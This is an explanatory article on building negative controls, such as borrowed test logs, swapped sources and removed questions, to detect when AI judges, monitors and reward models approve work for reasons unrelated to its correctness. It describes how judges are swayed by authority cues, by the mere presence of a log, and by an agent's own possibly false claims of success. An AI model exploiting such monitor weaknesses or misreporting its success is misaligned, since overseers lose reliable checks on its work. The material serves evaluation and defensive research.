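# Negative controls for detecting spurious approval by AI judges and monitors

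## What spurious approval is and how a negative control exposes it

A negative control repeats a test under conditions in which the supposed cause cannot produce the effect. If the effect appears anyway, something else produced it. Laboratory scientists have long run such controls, epidemiologists adopted them to find hidden bias in health records, and social scientists call them placebo tests. They are now also useful in artificial intelligence, where developers rely on one AI model to check the work of another. The checking model can approve work for reasons unrelated to its correctness, and a negative control can reveal this.

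### AI judges and what follows from their verdicts

A judge is a model that rates another system's output. The term here also covers the model's prompt, its settings and the parser that turns its text into a verdict. In a simple pipeline, one model answers a customer's question, and the judge receives the question, the answer and usually some evidence, such as the source the answer cites. Depending on the verdict, the answer may go to the customer, earn the first model a reward in training, or be held for human review. A monitor is a judge that runs during deployment and passes, flags or blocks outputs or actions as they come.

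Often no other check backs up the judge's verdict. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that deployed services use a judge where they have no test oracle, meaning no automatic way to establish the right result. In software development, according to *Bias in the Loop* (2026), judges rank candidate patches before anyone compiles or runs them, and can decide whether to accept a change or ask a person to review it. For agents that operate computers, *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that human-written checks cover only a handful of tasks. Developers therefore use judges to select training data and supply rewards, so a wrong approval rewards the agent for failing.

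### False acceptance and spurious approval

A false acceptance is the approval of a wrong output. A spurious approval is one that does not depend on the output being correct, so even a correct output can be spuriously approved. Anyone who has the right answers can count false acceptances, but identifying spurious approvals also requires knowing why the judge approved. The table applies both ideas to the judge that checks answers against a cited source.

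| | The approval depends on the source supporting the answer | The approval depends only on a citation being there |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer correct** | Sound approval | Spurious approval, with no visible error |
| **Answer wrong** | False acceptance: the judge checked the source, but the source was mistaken | False acceptance and spurious approval together |

The top right cell is easy to overlook because a judge that approves every answer with a citation will have a good record as long as the answers are good. We can't predict from that record how the judge will do when the answers get worse. The two faults also need different fixes, since better sources would help only a judge that reads them.

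Sun and colleagues applied a comparable standard to the agents themselves, with human annotators failing any run in which the agent had not obtained or verified its answer through the computer environment, even when the answer was right. AI judges often miss this sort of fault. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* cites a result by Mohammadi in which judges caught only 45% of the defects in an agent's steps when the final answer was correct.

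Experiments can provide direct evidence of spurious approval by changing something irrelevant and checking whether the verdict changes. In an example from *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), a judge correctly rejected wrong code, then approved the same code after the researchers added a cue of authority. The code was no better, so its quality cannot explain the change. In the published version of the study, Moon and colleagues (2026) report that such superficial features swayed every judge they tried, across five programming languages. Some features made judges too harsh instead. Asking the judges to write test cases before scoring did not fix the problem.

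A judge's stated reasons can leave out what influenced its verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared pairs of texts with labels attached, such as "Expert" or "LLM" for the source and 1950 or 2025 for the date. The labels influenced the verdicts, but the judges did not acknowledge them in their explanations. Both models are now old, and choosing between two texts is a different task from approving one. Still, an explanation that never mentions a cue is weak evidence that the cue had no effect.

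### How a lenient judge can look accurate

Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels and reporting the share that match. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) showed how much this match rate can hide. They had 14 language models write feedback on the mistakes in 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. All 14 models then judged each item of feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models for comparison.

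The true positive rate, the share of valid feedback that a judge labelled valid, was above 96% for most of the models. The true negative rate, the share of invalid feedback that a judge labelled invalid, was typically below 25%. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which labelled 53.5% of the invalid items correctly but only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest of any model. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so missing most of it lowered the judges' overall accuracy only slightly. AICET's project page, *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, describes such a judge as "essentially rubber-stamping everything".

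Suppose a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are correct.

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 864 | 36 | 900 |
| Wrong outputs | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Total | 939 | 61 | 1,000 |

The judge is right 864 + 25 = 889 times, an accuracy of 88.9%. A rule that approves everything would score 90%. Of the judge's 939 approvals, 75 are wrong, or 8%, so its approval raises the chance that an output is correct only from 90% to 92%. Its rejections are less reliable, since 36 of the 61 are of correct outputs.

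If the first model deteriorates until only half of its outputs are correct, the same judge approves 480 correct outputs and 375 wrong ones. The judge's approval rate falls only from 93.9% to 85.5%, while the share of correct outputs falls from 90% to 50%.

Part of the problem is that two raters who both approve nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. The judge in the table has a kappa of about 0.25, despite its 88.9% raw agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) examined 21 judges and found that the correction lowered every judge's agreement score, by 33 to 41 percentage points on one widely used benchmark.

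The 25% figure comes from models that date from 2025 or earlier, and other models and tasks give different rates. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six models, current as of November 2026, on short programs, some with planted bugs. The models accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs. Acceptance rates were much higher where the wrong work looked finished. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches for a real web framework, 55 of them wrong even though they passed the benchmark's original tests. The models could run their own tests, but each accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches at every effort setting. Some of those verdicts may be defensible, because for 32 of the 55 the task description may not require the behaviour that the patch gets wrong.

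Those are all rates of false acceptance, so they do not distinguish a judge that studied a patch and missed a subtle defect from one that never used the evidence. Sun and colleagues came closer to identifying the cause in a study of 27 judges of computer-using agents, where wrong approvals outnumbered wrong rejections three to one. When the researchers removed the agent's written thoughts and actions and left the screenshots, 22.7% of verdicts flipped, compared with 6–9% when they reran the same judge with some randomness. The judges evidently relied on the agent's account, which may include a false claim of success. But the text also held real information, such as what the agent had typed, so removing it took away both good and bad grounds for a verdict, which a negative control has to separate.

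### From the laboratory to the flu season

To find out whether a drug kills bacteria, a biologist adds the drug, dissolved in a solvent, to one dish and the solvent alone to another. The second dish, the negative control, gets everything except the drug. If the bacteria die there too, the drug cannot be the reason, and the biologist has cause to suspect the solvent or the handling of the dishes.

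Epidemiologists usually cannot run a control experiment, because they study what people have already done. Instead, they look for an exposure that could not have caused the outcome, or an outcome that the exposure could not have affected, in a setting where the suspected bias would still operate. Any association there suggests that bias. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) credits Lipsitch and colleagues with popularising the term "negative control" in epidemiology, in a 2010 paper that drew on the use of such controls in experiments.

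In a well-known case, observational studies had found that older people who got the influenza vaccine were much less likely to die during the influenza season than those who did not. The vaccine might have protected them, or healthier people might have been more likely to get vaccinated. Lisa Jackson and colleagues tested the second explanation in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006). They followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over across eight years and compared deaths among the vaccinated and unvaccinated before, during and after each influenza season. Before the season, there is little influenza for a vaccine to prevent, but any difference in health between the two groups already exists.

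| Period | Relative risk of death, vaccinated against unvaccinated | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before influenza season | 0.39 | 0.33–0.47 |
| During influenza season | 0.56 | 0.52–0.61 |
| After influenza season | 0.74 | 0.67–0.80 |

Vaccinated people were 61% less likely to die than unvaccinated people before the season began, and 44% less likely during it. The vaccine could hardly have produced the pre-season difference. Jackson and colleagues concluded that relatively healthy people were getting vaccinated more often, and that this bias was large enough to account for the whole association during the season. They also made the conventional statistical adjustment for illnesses in patients' medical records, but it moved the estimates further from "no effect" in every period. Without the pre-season comparison, a researcher could have mistaken the adjusted estimates for more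 accurate ones.

The vaccine may still work, because a real benefit can exist alongside a bias large enough to explain the observed one. In NBC New York's *Flu Vaccine*, Lisa Jackson advised older people to keep getting vaccinated. The control discredited one estimate of the benefit and gave later researchers a standard to meet. A 2008 study led by Michael L. Jackson, which MDedge summarised, at first found a 40% reduction in pneumonia risk before the influenza season. That reduction essentially vanished once the researchers accounted for frail and sick patients, as it should if the adjustment had dealt with the bias.

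### A code-review judge and its test log

The same reasoning applies to an AI judge. The investigator removes every legitimate ground for approval, leaves the suspected spurious cause in place, and reruns the judge. Something other than those grounds must explain any approvals that remain.

A company might use an AI judge to review code before it enters the company's software. For each change, the judge sees the task description, the patch that a coding model wrote, and a test log, which is the text printed while the tests run. It is told to approve only if the log shows that the tests for this task ran on this patch and passed. Such a log is a good reason to approve, though tests can miss defects. But the judge may be approving just because a log is present. Test logs look much alike, with a column of test names and a count of passes at the end. If most patches that come with a tidy log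 are good, a judge could do well without reading the logs.

For a negative control, the investigator might replace the log with an equally tidy one from an unrelated patch. This replacement is placebo evidence because it looks like what the judge should consult but provides no evidence about the patch being judged. The judge's instructions mean it should now withhold approval, even if the patch works. If it approves anyway, the results in the log can't justify the approval. One possible explanation is that the judge approved because a log was present. Another is that it based its approval on the code and disregarded the instruction about tests.

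Two experiments give reason to doubt that a log would influence a judge much. In a 2026 study by Zhan and colleagues, cited by Farrag, telling two judges that all tests had passed did not significantly change their judgments. In Farrag's own experiment, reviewers who saw genuine results from running each program on the examples in its specification became slightly less likely to accept buggy code, with 22 acceptances turning into rejections and 5 rejections into acceptances. However, authority cues swayed the judges in Moon and colleagues' study, and computer-use judges gave weight to an agent's own story. Neither Zhan's experiment nor Farrag's settles how a judge would treat a convincing log that belongs to a different patch, because Zhan's judges were given only a bare claim rather than a full log, and Farrag's reviewers saw real evidence about the code.

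## Conditions a control must meet

A negative control made by replacing a test log with one from another patch gives a misleading result if the new log gives the judge some real reason to approve, or if it looks so odd that the judge stops behaving as it normally does. Epidemiologists and social scientists have described what a control needs in order to reveal bias, and most of their requirements also apply to AI judges.

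### No causal link and a shared bias

Lipsitch and colleagues set two conditions in their 2010 paper, and Bots and colleagues restate them in their guidance. First, the exposure must not cause the control outcome or, where the control replaces the exposure, the control exposure must not cause the outcome. Second, the control must share the bias structure of the association under study, so that whatever distorts the main comparison can distort the control too.

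The pre-season comparison in the influenza study met both conditions. A control that meets only one is of little use. Deaths from pneumonia during the season would share the bias, but the vaccine may prevent some of them. The day of the week on which people were born has no causal link with vaccination, but it is also unrelated to their health, so it would show no association even if the study were biased.

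Let U be the unmeasured common causes of an exposure A and an outcome Y, such as frailty. Lipsitch and colleagues called a control outcome N "U-comparable" with Y if the same causes also connect A with N. Let N(a) be the value N would take if a person's exposure were a. If A has no effect on N, then N(a) = N for every a. U-comparability adds that N depends on U and is independent of A once U is held fixed (N ⊥ A | U). Among equally frail people, vaccination would not predict death before the season. If it does predict death in the study, the researchers have not fully accounted for frailty.

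*Negative controls* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023) bases the reasoning on two statements, E, that the main comparison has no unmeasured confounding, and C, that the control comparison is unbiased. Researchers can check C against data because they know the true effect in the control is zero. If E implies C, a biased control is evidence of confounding in the main study. If C implies E, an unbiased control is reassuring. Each implication needs its own argument. E does not imply C if the control has an extra bias. C does not imply E if the control lacks one of the main study's biases, or if two opposing biases cancel out in the control but not in the main study.

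Causes rarely match exactly in practice. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide beforehand whether a control must share every confounder or only the most important ones, and whether the confounders' effects must be similar in size or only in direction. They also call for strict checks that no causal link exists. For drug safety studies, they recommend a checklist that requires the outcome to be absent from the adverse reactions on the drug's label and from the literature on drug-induced disease. Trials and large observational studies must also have looked for a link and failed to find one.

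### Effect, bias and sampling error

Social scientists reached similar conditions by a different route. Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, in *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, argue that a placebo test is informative when it is more likely to fail if the main study's assumptions are false than if they are true, a principle they derive from Bayes' rule. They begin by splitting the estimate from the main study into three parts:

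δ̂ = δ + b + ε

The true average effect is δ. The bias, b, is the amount by which the method would be wrong on average over many repetitions, and ε is sampling error. Researchers see only the total, δ̂. A placebo test repeats the analysis with one component altered, and its estimate splits in the same way:

δ̂ₚ = δₚ + bₚ + εₚ

One of their examples is a 2018 study by Peisakhin and Rozenas of Ukraine's 2014 election. Precincts with a better signal for Russian television news voted more heavily for pro-Russian parties. The news may have had an effect on votes, or the comparison may have been biased because the signal was better in places that already favoured Russia. As a placebo test, Peisakhin and Rozenas replaced the news signal with the signal for Russian sports television and found no such association. The table applies the conditions to that test, with BA standing for the assumptions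 under which the main estimate is unbiased.

| Condition | In symbols | In the sports-signal test |
|---|---|---|
| No average treatment effect | δₚ = 0 | Russian sports broadcasts do not change votes |
| Linked bias assumptions | BA true ⇒ bₚ = 0 | If pro-Russian areas do not get better news signals, they do not get better sports signals either |
| Linked violation of bias assumptions | BA false ⇒ bₚ ≠ 0 | If pro-Russian areas do get better news signals, they get better sports signals too |

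Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe's *Supporting Information for "Placebo Tests for Causal Inference"* gives short proofs. If the main study is unbiased, the conditions reduce the placebo estimate to sampling error, δ̂ₚ = εₚ. Any association in the placebo test is then due to chance, and a test at the 5% level fails at most 5% of the time. If the main study is biased, δ̂ₚ = bₚ + εₚ with bₚ ≠ 0, and the test fails more often than in the unbiased case. This second proof also requires the sampling error to have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution.

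The absence of a treatment effect corresponds to Lipsitch's "no causal link", and the two linked conditions together correspond to the shared bias structure. The linked bias assumptions guard against false alarms from a bias that exists only in the placebo test, while the linked violation guards against false reassurance from a placebo test that lacks the bias in the main analysis. Neither requires bₚ to equal b, and the two biases may even point in opposite directions. Subtracting the placebo estimate from the main one to correct the bias requires the much stronger assumption that the biases are equal.

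Eggers and colleagues add matching conditions for the standard errors, which indicate how far estimates should vary by chance. They cite Fowler and Hall's re-examination of a claim that shark attacks reduced Woodrow Wilson's vote in New Jersey's beach counties in 1916. Fowler and Hall repeated the analysis for 593 combinations of state and election year without shark attacks. They found a significant effect in 27% of them, when chance should have produced one in about 5%. The original analysis had treated each county's vote as independent, although political events may shift the vote in coastal counties together.

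Someone testing a judge could make the same mistake by counting ten reruns on one patch as ten independent results. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) switched to the task as its unit of analysis in a revised version.

### The no-effect condition for a judge

Lipsitch and colleagues wrote about patients, and Eggers and colleagues about voters. Neither group published an application of its conditions to AI judges, so the conditions here are adaptations. Researchers who study AI judges already follow some of the practices that the adapted conditions call for.

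For a judge, the no-effect condition is that the control leaves no legitimate ground for approval. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) write a(y, w) for whether an output y is acceptable given w, the material it has to respect, such as a source or an instruction. If a control replaces w with other material w′, a(y, w′) must be "not acceptable" for every item in the test. Kumar and colleagues use the notation to say what a judge needs to see, and using it to define a control is part of the adaptation.

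A negative control must remove everything that could justify approval, and it fails to do so if the judge can verify a correct answer from its own knowledge. Suppose a judge has to check the claim that Paris is the capital of France against a source, and an investigator swaps the source for a page about gardening. The judge can still verify the claim without the source. If it approves, it may have ignored an instruction to rely on the source, but its approval still depends on the answer being correct, so the approval is not spurious.

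In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave judges 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had already labelled. In one condition, they replaced the true evidence with items written for other claims, so the correct answer was "not enough information". A judge with 9 billion parameters still reached a verdict on 43 claims, and one with 27 billion parameters did so on 21. But 27 of the 43 verdicts and 17 of the 21 matched the fact-checkers' label, more than guessing would explain. Pavlíček and colleagues do not treat these verdicts as clear errors, because models often answer correctly from memory.

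Telling the judge to ignore what it knows may not help. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examined judges that grade answers by comparing them with a reference answer. When the researchers swapped the reference for a different one, the judges tended to stick with their own beliefs. The problem almost disappeared when the new reference agreed with those beliefs, so the judges could evidently do the task but overrode references that contradicted them. It is safer to choose items that the judge cannot verify for itself. An investigator can find them by first asking the judge about each item without any evidence and excluding those it gets right.

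Borrowed evidence can also happen to be relevant. One claim used by Pavlíček and colleagues was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and one borrowed item mentioned a prank website called React 365. In a procedure where one model audits quotations that others put forward, the 9-billion-parameter model mistakenly accepted this item as refuting the claim, although the two share only a number. If the item had discussed vegan diets, however, it might have justified a verdict. Someone therefore has to compare borrowed evidence with the item it now accompanies, because knowing that it came from elsewhere doesn't establish that it is irrelevant.

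Preferably, the investigator should not be the only person who checks that a control leaves the correct verdict unchanged. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) had people decide whether small edits to a text changed the correct verdict. Two of the five types of edit intended to be harmless fell below the required level of agreement. About one reader in three thought that making a reference more precise changed what the sentence claimed. For the remaining types, agreement was at least 97%.

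### The shared-bias condition for a judge

The shared-bias condition is that whatever causes spurious approval in normal use must also act in the control. A blank input removes legitimate grounds for approval, but it may also remove the cause of spurious approval. For example, a judge that approves anything with a tidy log will reject when the log is deleted, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that it reads logs carefully.

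Blank inputs are a fair test for causes of spurious approval that don't depend on the input's content, such as a habit of approving everything. A judge could pass that test but fail one that includes a misleading log, so results from different kinds of control should not be averaged together. The revised version of *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* analyzes its kinds of null test separately.

Placebo evidence comes closer to normal use, but it can also change how the judge behaves. In one of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a plausible but wrong document of the same length as the true source raised the judge's unfounded complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. If mismatched material makes a judge stricter, the judge may reject outputs that it would spuriously approve in normal use. A low approval rate in the control would then understate the rate of spurious approval.

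Both runs must also use the same judge, with the same model, prompt, parser and settings. Kumar and colleagues kept their prompts identical to the byte except for the block that held the source. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) explains why a change of model is hard to correct for afterwards. The judge's baseline, its criterion (how much evidence it requires before it approves) and its ability to tell outputs apart can all change independently, so the new judge is not just stricter or more lenient by a fixed amount.

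A borrowed log should go exactly where the original was, because small details of presentation can affect the verdict. In Pavlíček and colleagues' study, changing only the order of the passages changed whether the verdict was correct on about 8% of claims. The parser also needs care, because a search for the word "approve" might match a passage that the judge is merely quoting.

### Approval rates and contrasts

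When a judge approves code presented with a borrowed log, the approval alone is not enough to tell whether the judge relied on the log or on the code. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025) draw a distinction that helps separate these explanations in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*. A potential outcome is the result a person or object would have under a particular treatment, whether or not they receive it.

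A null treatment-control is a treatment that should produce no change at all, such as sitting quietly in an experiment on coffee and blood pressure. A null contrast-control is a difference between two treatments that should be zero, such as the difference between caffeinated and decaffeinated coffee in their short-term effect on body weight. The non-null versions of these controls, where the result should differ from zero, correspond to positive controls.

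Applied to the code-review judge, let Aᵢ(w) equal 1 if the judge approves patch i when it sees log w, and 0 if it does not. There are then two things to check:

Aᵢ(borrowed log) = 0

Aᵢ(borrowed log) − Aᵢ(no log) = 0

The first equation holds for a judge that follows its instruction to approve a patch based only on the patch's own tests. The second holds for a judge whose decision is not affected by the mere presence of a log. The table shows two invented judges whose results are the same on the first check but very different on the second.

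| Approval rate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| With the patch's own passing log | 90% | 90% |
| With a borrowed log | 70% | 70% |
| With no log | 65% | 10% |
| Borrowed log minus no log | 5 points | 60 points |

Both judges approve 70% of patches without proper evidence. Judge 1 would have approved most of them without any log, so it seems to rely on the code or to be lenient in general. Judge 2 rarely approves a patch without a log, but it accepts almost any log.

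The table also illustrates the formula of Eggers and colleagues. For Judge 2, the patch's own log raises approvals by 80 points compared with no log. This difference is δ̂, which combines the effect of the log's contents with a bias from the log's presence. The placebo estimate, δ̂ₚ, is 60 points, although the borrowed log contains no information about the patch. The 80 points therefore don't prove that the judge uses the test results, since much of the increase could come from the log's presence. We can attribute exactly 20 points to the log's contents only if we assume that both kinds of log produce the same bias.

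### Placebo treatments, outcomes and populations

Eggers and colleagues classify placebo tests by whether they replace the treatment, the outcome or the population. Everything else should stay as close as possible to the main study. The middle column gives examples from their paper, and the right-hand column gives adaptations for the code-review judge.

| What changes | In the study of Russian television | For the code-review judge |
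|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Signal for Russian sports instead of news | A log from an unrelated patch instead of the patch's own |
| Outcome | Share of Russian speakers in the precinct instead of votes | A verdict on the spelling in the patch's comments instead of on the code |
| Population | People with satellite television, who do not depend on the local signal | Patches that change only the written documentation, which the tests do not check |

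Eggers and colleagues found 64 placebo outcome tests, 34 placebo treatment tests and 12 placebo population tests published in four leading political science journals between 2009 and 2018. The researchers who ran these tests mostly used existing data, which often includes a second outcome. An investigator who controls what a judge sees will usually find it easier to replace the treatment.

Placebo outcomes and populations are still useful. If a log of passing tests raises the judge's rating of the spelling, the log is creating a general good impression. But the no-effect condition needs defending, because passing tests may be weak evidence of a careful programmer, and careful programmers may spell better. Eggers and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a study that linked gun availability in the United States to murders in Mexico. The study used suicides and accidents in Mexico as placebo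 outcomes, but an American ban on assault weapons could in principle affect those too.

The usual worry with placebo populations is whether they share the bias. Ukrainians who own satellite televisions may be richer and more mobile than other Ukrainians, and so subject to different biases. Similarly, a judge might approve every documentation change, with or without a log, in which case the test would not show how it treats logs that accompany code.

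### One valid control and two invalid ones for code review

Suppose a coding model has written a patch that changes how a program reads delivery dates from a supplier's file. The judge sees no sample of the file, so it cannot tell from the code alone whether the program will read the dates correctly. For the control, the investigator replaces the patch's test log with one from a patch to the program's login page. Both logs come from the same testing tool and have about the same length and number of passing tests.

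This control can meet every condition, if the investigator makes some checks:

- **No effect.** None of the tests in the borrowed log should run the code that reads dates. The borrowed log must also come from a version of the program without the new patch, because a full test run on a later version could contain real evidence about it. The task description should not include a remark such as "all tests pass".
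- **Linked violation.** If the judge normally approves because it sees a neat column of passes, that column is still there, in the same place and format.
- **Linked bias assumptions.** The borrowed log should not introduce a new temptation. A line such as "approved by the security team" would add a cue of authority that ordinary logs lack, and a judge that handles ordinary logs well might fall for it.
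- **Sampling error.** The investigator repeats the swap on many patches, draws the borrowed logs at random and treats the patch, not the individual run, as the unit of analysis.
- **Same judge.** The model, prompt, parser and settings are those the company uses every day.

If the judge approves such patches much more often than it does with no log, the log's presence is influencing it.

Now suppose the investigator makes the same swap with a patch that corrects a leap-year calculation. Any capable model can recall that years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400, and can check whether three lines of code apply the rule correctly. If the judge approves, it has broken the company's rule about test logs, which the company may well want to know. But the approval may depend on the patch being correct, so the no-effect condition fails and the result is not evidence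 of spurious approval.

The other invalid control uses the delivery-date patch again, with the log deleted. This time the judge has no legitimate ground for approval, but the suspected cause, the presence of a log, is gone too. A judge that reads logs carefully and one that approves any patch with a log would both reject every patch here, so the control cannot distinguish them. The run without a log is a useful baseline for the run with the borrowed log, but it cannot replace that run.

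### What randomised reruns make unnecessary

An investigator with only the company's records would have to compare past approvals of patches with and without tidy logs. Easy tasks may produce both tidy logs and good patches, so the two groups would differ in more than their logs. The investigator would have to list the common causes, adjust for those on record and argue that the control shares the rest. U-comparability matters here because some of the causes are unknown.

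In randomised reruns, the investigator randomly assigns logs to patches, so the difficulty of a task cannot influence the log. The investigator therefore does not need to list confounders, adjust for them, or show that the control shares them. Researchers never see both potential outcomes for one person, because nobody can drink caffeinated and decaffeinated coffee at the same moment. But a model that keeps no memory between calls can review the same patch with each log, starting from the same point each time, so each patch serves as its own comparison. Its verdicts may still vary at random, which is a reason to repeat each review.

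Even with randomisation, the investigator has to establish that a borrowed log is irrelevant and that the suspected cause is still in place. There can still be faults in how the experiment is run. Hunter and colleagues imagine that some of the coffee drinkers wait in a quiet room and others in a room where a television shows live election results. The stress of the election only makes the results noisier if chance decides who waits where, but it looks like an effect of caffeine if the people who drank caffeinated coffee mostly wait by the television. An experiment on a judge would have the same fault if all the normal reviews ran before the provider updated the model and all the controls ran afterwards. Running them in mixed order avoids this.

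A harder problem is that a change can convey more than the investigator intended. Hunter and colleagues describe a survey experiment by Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey about the use of force against a hypothetical country. Participants who were told that the country was a democracy also tended to assume that it was rich, in Europe, and mostly white and Christian. Similarly, a judge that sees a log about a login page next to a patch about delivery dates may infer that someone has mixed up the files or faked the evidence. Borrowing the log from a patch to a nearby part of the program makes the mismatch less obvious, but it also makes the borrowed tests more likely to exercise the new code.

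## Controls that remove or swap the evidence the judge should check

An investigator can remove a judge's grounds for approval by withholding the question or source, or by replacing it with one from another item, as with the borrowed test log. If the judge grades against a reference answer, the investigator can swap that answer for a different one. The output under review and the rest of the prompt stay the same. The table shows how a working judge should respond, assuming it cannot verify the output from its own knowledge.

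| What the judge receives | What a working judge does |
|---|---|
| The item's own source | Approves outputs that the source supports and rejects those it contradicts |
| No source | Says that it cannot verify the output |
| Another item's source | Says that it cannot verify the output, or that the source does not match |
| A swapped reference answer | Approves answers that match the new reference and rejects the rest |

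A judge given a swapped reference still has something to check against, so it should sometimes approve, but it should never approve when the source is missing or wrong.

Many judges can only approve or reject. Such a judge is right not to approve when the evidence is missing, but its rejection could mean either "nothing here supports this answer", which is justified, or "this answer is wrong", which is not. If possible, the investigator should give the judge a third option, "cannot verify", as Pavlíček and colleagues did with their label for insufficient information. The judge must also have this option in the normal runs, or the control and normal runs will no longer use the same judge. If the company's judge has only two verdicts, the investigator can keep them and read the judge's stated reasons, though those reasons can be incomplete.

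### Choosing a donor and checking it

The donor, the item that supplies the replacement question or source, should come from the same task and have the same format and about the same length. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a donor for each of 6,500 medical questions, choosing one of similar length from the same original dataset with a comparable number of answer options. In 6,488 of the pairs, the lengths differed by at most five words or 10%, a limit set in advance.

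It is harder to decide how close the donor's subject should be. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested several distances on reward models, which give a response a numerical score instead of a verdict. They scored each response under its own prompt, four random prompts from other items, the four most similar prompts in the dataset, and three new prompts that asked for something else on a related task. Related prompts mostly lowered the scores less than random ones did. ArmoRM's scores fell by 3.65 standard deviations for a random prompt but only 1.90 for a related one. A judge that notices a random donor may therefore miss a closely related one, so both are worth running and reporting separately.

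Some donor prompts might also get high or low scores regardless of the response. To test this, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every response with the same stock reply and scored it under the original and donor prompts. The original prompt no longer scored higher than random prompts, so the mismatch explained the earlier fall in scores. Against related prompts, two models still gave the original prompt the highest score 43% and 47% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. For those two models, part of the apparent penalty came from the donor prompts.

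Checking that the donor supports nothing in the output is fairly easy for short answers. *Judging Against the Reference* had GPT-5 write plausible but wrong reference answers, asked all thirteen judges in the study whether each was right, and dropped any that even one judge accepted. People then checked the remaining items by hand.

A long source takes more work to check. A search for names, dates and figures that also occur in the output will catch the obvious overlaps. An entailment model, which estimates whether a statement follows from a text, could screen the rest, but a person should still read at least a sample of the pairs. Kumar and colleagues tried such a model on answers with their true sources. The median score was 0.986 for claims that contained a marked error and 0.995 for error-free claims, so the scores barely distinguished the two.

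The replacement must also leave the formatting intact. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that omitting the end-of-text marker reduced the penalty for a random prompt by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five main models that use one. An investigator who omitted the marker could wrongly conclude that the prompt has little effect on a reward model's scores.

### Reward models without the question

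Developers often use a reward model to choose the best of several solutions written by another model. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, asked whether a reward model's scores depend on the problem a solution is meant to solve. They took mathematics problems from several public benchmarks, ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions, and generated 32 solutions to each. They then rescored the solutions after removing the question, or after shuffling the questions so that each solution came with the wrong one. In other conditions, they put random numbers into the questions or cut some or all of the steps from the solutions.

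Removing the question generally changed the scores less than cutting steps from the solution or showing a different question. Of the changes to the question, changing the numbers affected the scores most, especially on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

The researchers also measured how well the reward models chose between solutions. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on four benchmarks. The "no selection" column shows the results without a reward model.

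| Reward model | No selection | Question shown | Question removed | Wrong question shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 solutions | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scoring whole solutions, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scoring each step, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Without the question, the three reward models still produced 81%, 71% and 77% of the improvement they produced with it. Xu and colleagues concluded that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent rather than whether it answers the question.

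The experiment doesn't show that the high scores were spurious, because removing the question leaves some legitimate grounds for a high score. A judge can spot an arithmetic slip without the question, and a solution often repeats the figures it starts from. The candidates were also all attempts at the same problem, so a model that picks the most coherent one will often pick a correct one, even if it has to guess what the problem was.

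The wrong-question condition is closer to a valid control, since a correct solution to one problem is normally a wrong solution to another. Here the two Llama models did no better than no selection at all. We should expect this from a working reward model, because if every candidate answers the wrong question, they all deserve a low score and any ranking among them is arbitrary. We need to know whether the scores fell, but Xu and colleagues reported the absolute size of the change in each score, which treats a rise and a fall alike. Their results therefore don't show how often a reward model would accept a solution to the wrong problem.

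Two later studies relevant to this had different results. Zheng and colleagues used their matched donors to test a medical process reward model, which scores each step of a chain of reasoning. They replaced the patient's case and left the reasoning unchanged. The model's verdict stayed the same on 96.68% of 113,610 steps. It also stayed the same on 96.59% of the steps containing an error that physicians had classed as a failure to fit the patient, such as giving an adult dose to a child.

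Zheng and colleagues warn that the original labels no longer apply after the swap. The result therefore does not prove that the model ignores the patient. A general medical fact remains correct for any patient, but a step that was right for the first patient may be wrong for the second. Some of the unchanged verdicts are thus correct, though nobody knows how many. To calculate a rate of unfounded approval, physicians would first have to relabel a sample of the steps against the donor case. Still, a model that compared each step with the case would probably have changed its verdict more often.

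General-purpose reward models for chat did much better. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's study, five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored responses 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations lower when they were paired with a random wrong prompt. The models scored a response higher under its own prompt than under all four random ones 88–99% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A chat response paired with an unrelated prompt is often plainly off topic, which may make the mismatch easier to detect than in a page of algebra.

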